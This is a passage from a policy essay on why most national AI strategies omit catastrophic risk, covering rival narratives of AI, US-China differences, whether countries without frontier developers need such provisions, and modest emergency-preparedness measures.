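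The other explanation is that governments disagree about the risk. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three rival accounts of AI: that it threatens human survival, that governments should let it develop as fast as possible, and that its present harms, such as surveillance and racial bias, matter most. Each account leads to a different policy and makes the others' priorities look like a distraction. The paper examines one text for each account, from a research institute, an investor and an advocacy-minded research group, and does not test whether governments hold these views. The summits suggest that some do. Vance's speech in Paris was close to the second account, and the Paris statement's attention to jobs and inclusion fits the third better than the first.

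The major powers, though, disagree mostly about how to respond to the danger, not about whether it exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a collection of public statements in which leaders in both China and the United States express concern about losing control of AI. It also cites a comparison of more than 40 policy documents from the two countries, which found that American developers tested for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese developers acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. Distrust makes joint limits even harder. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China would see any agreement to limit its AI capabilities as arms control, which it has long viewed with suspicion.

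Most strategies from before 2023 that omit catastrophic risk probably do so because they followed old templates. Templates cannot explain why the United States revoked an existing duty, or why governments retreated from the Seoul commitments at later summits, because those governments knew about the risk.

### Does every country need to cover it?

The omission of catastrophic risk from most national strategies may not matter. Only a few countries have companies that can train the most advanced models, and a duty on developers achieves little elsewhere. Zambia's two or three AI officials could reasonably spend their time on other issues.

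This objection is correct about the development of AI, and it shows that counting strategies can be the wrong measure. Suppose five of the 95 countries host every frontier developer. If only those five impose a duty, 5 percent of countries cover the risk but all frontier development is subject to a duty. If only the other 90 impose one, coverage is 95 percent by country and no developer has to do anything at home. (They might still have to comply in order to sell abroad, as they do in the EU.)

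That argument is less convincing for misuse and emergencies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that catastrophic harm can occur anywhere, "whether a model is built in San Francisco or Shenzhen". Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A virus made with the model's help would not stay in one country. Governments of countries with no AI developers still run hospitals, power grids and laboratories, and some of these countries host large data centres for foreign companies.

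Australia shows how a country can overlook a risk that others have already assessed. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* points out that Australia has no national risk assessment. Using Britain's as a benchmark, the article judges loss of control over AI to be comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. Australia prepares for pandemics even though it expects most to begin elsewhere.

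A national AI strategy may not be the best place for these preparations. Under a 2004 UN Security Council resolution, every country must already have laws to stop terrorists from acquiring biological weapons, whether or not the terrorists use AI. A strategy that doesn't mention such weapons may therefore leave no legal gap. But few countries have an older law that assigns responsibility for loss of control over AI.

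Countries without developers could meet a more modest standard than the EU's by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, including AI in their emergency plans and deciding which office would receive a warning from abroad. Choosing an office would take little effort, yet only seven of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable arrangements for exchanging such warnings. Copying a paragraph about existential risk would take even less and would raise a country's score to "mention", but it would not help anyone respond to an emergency.
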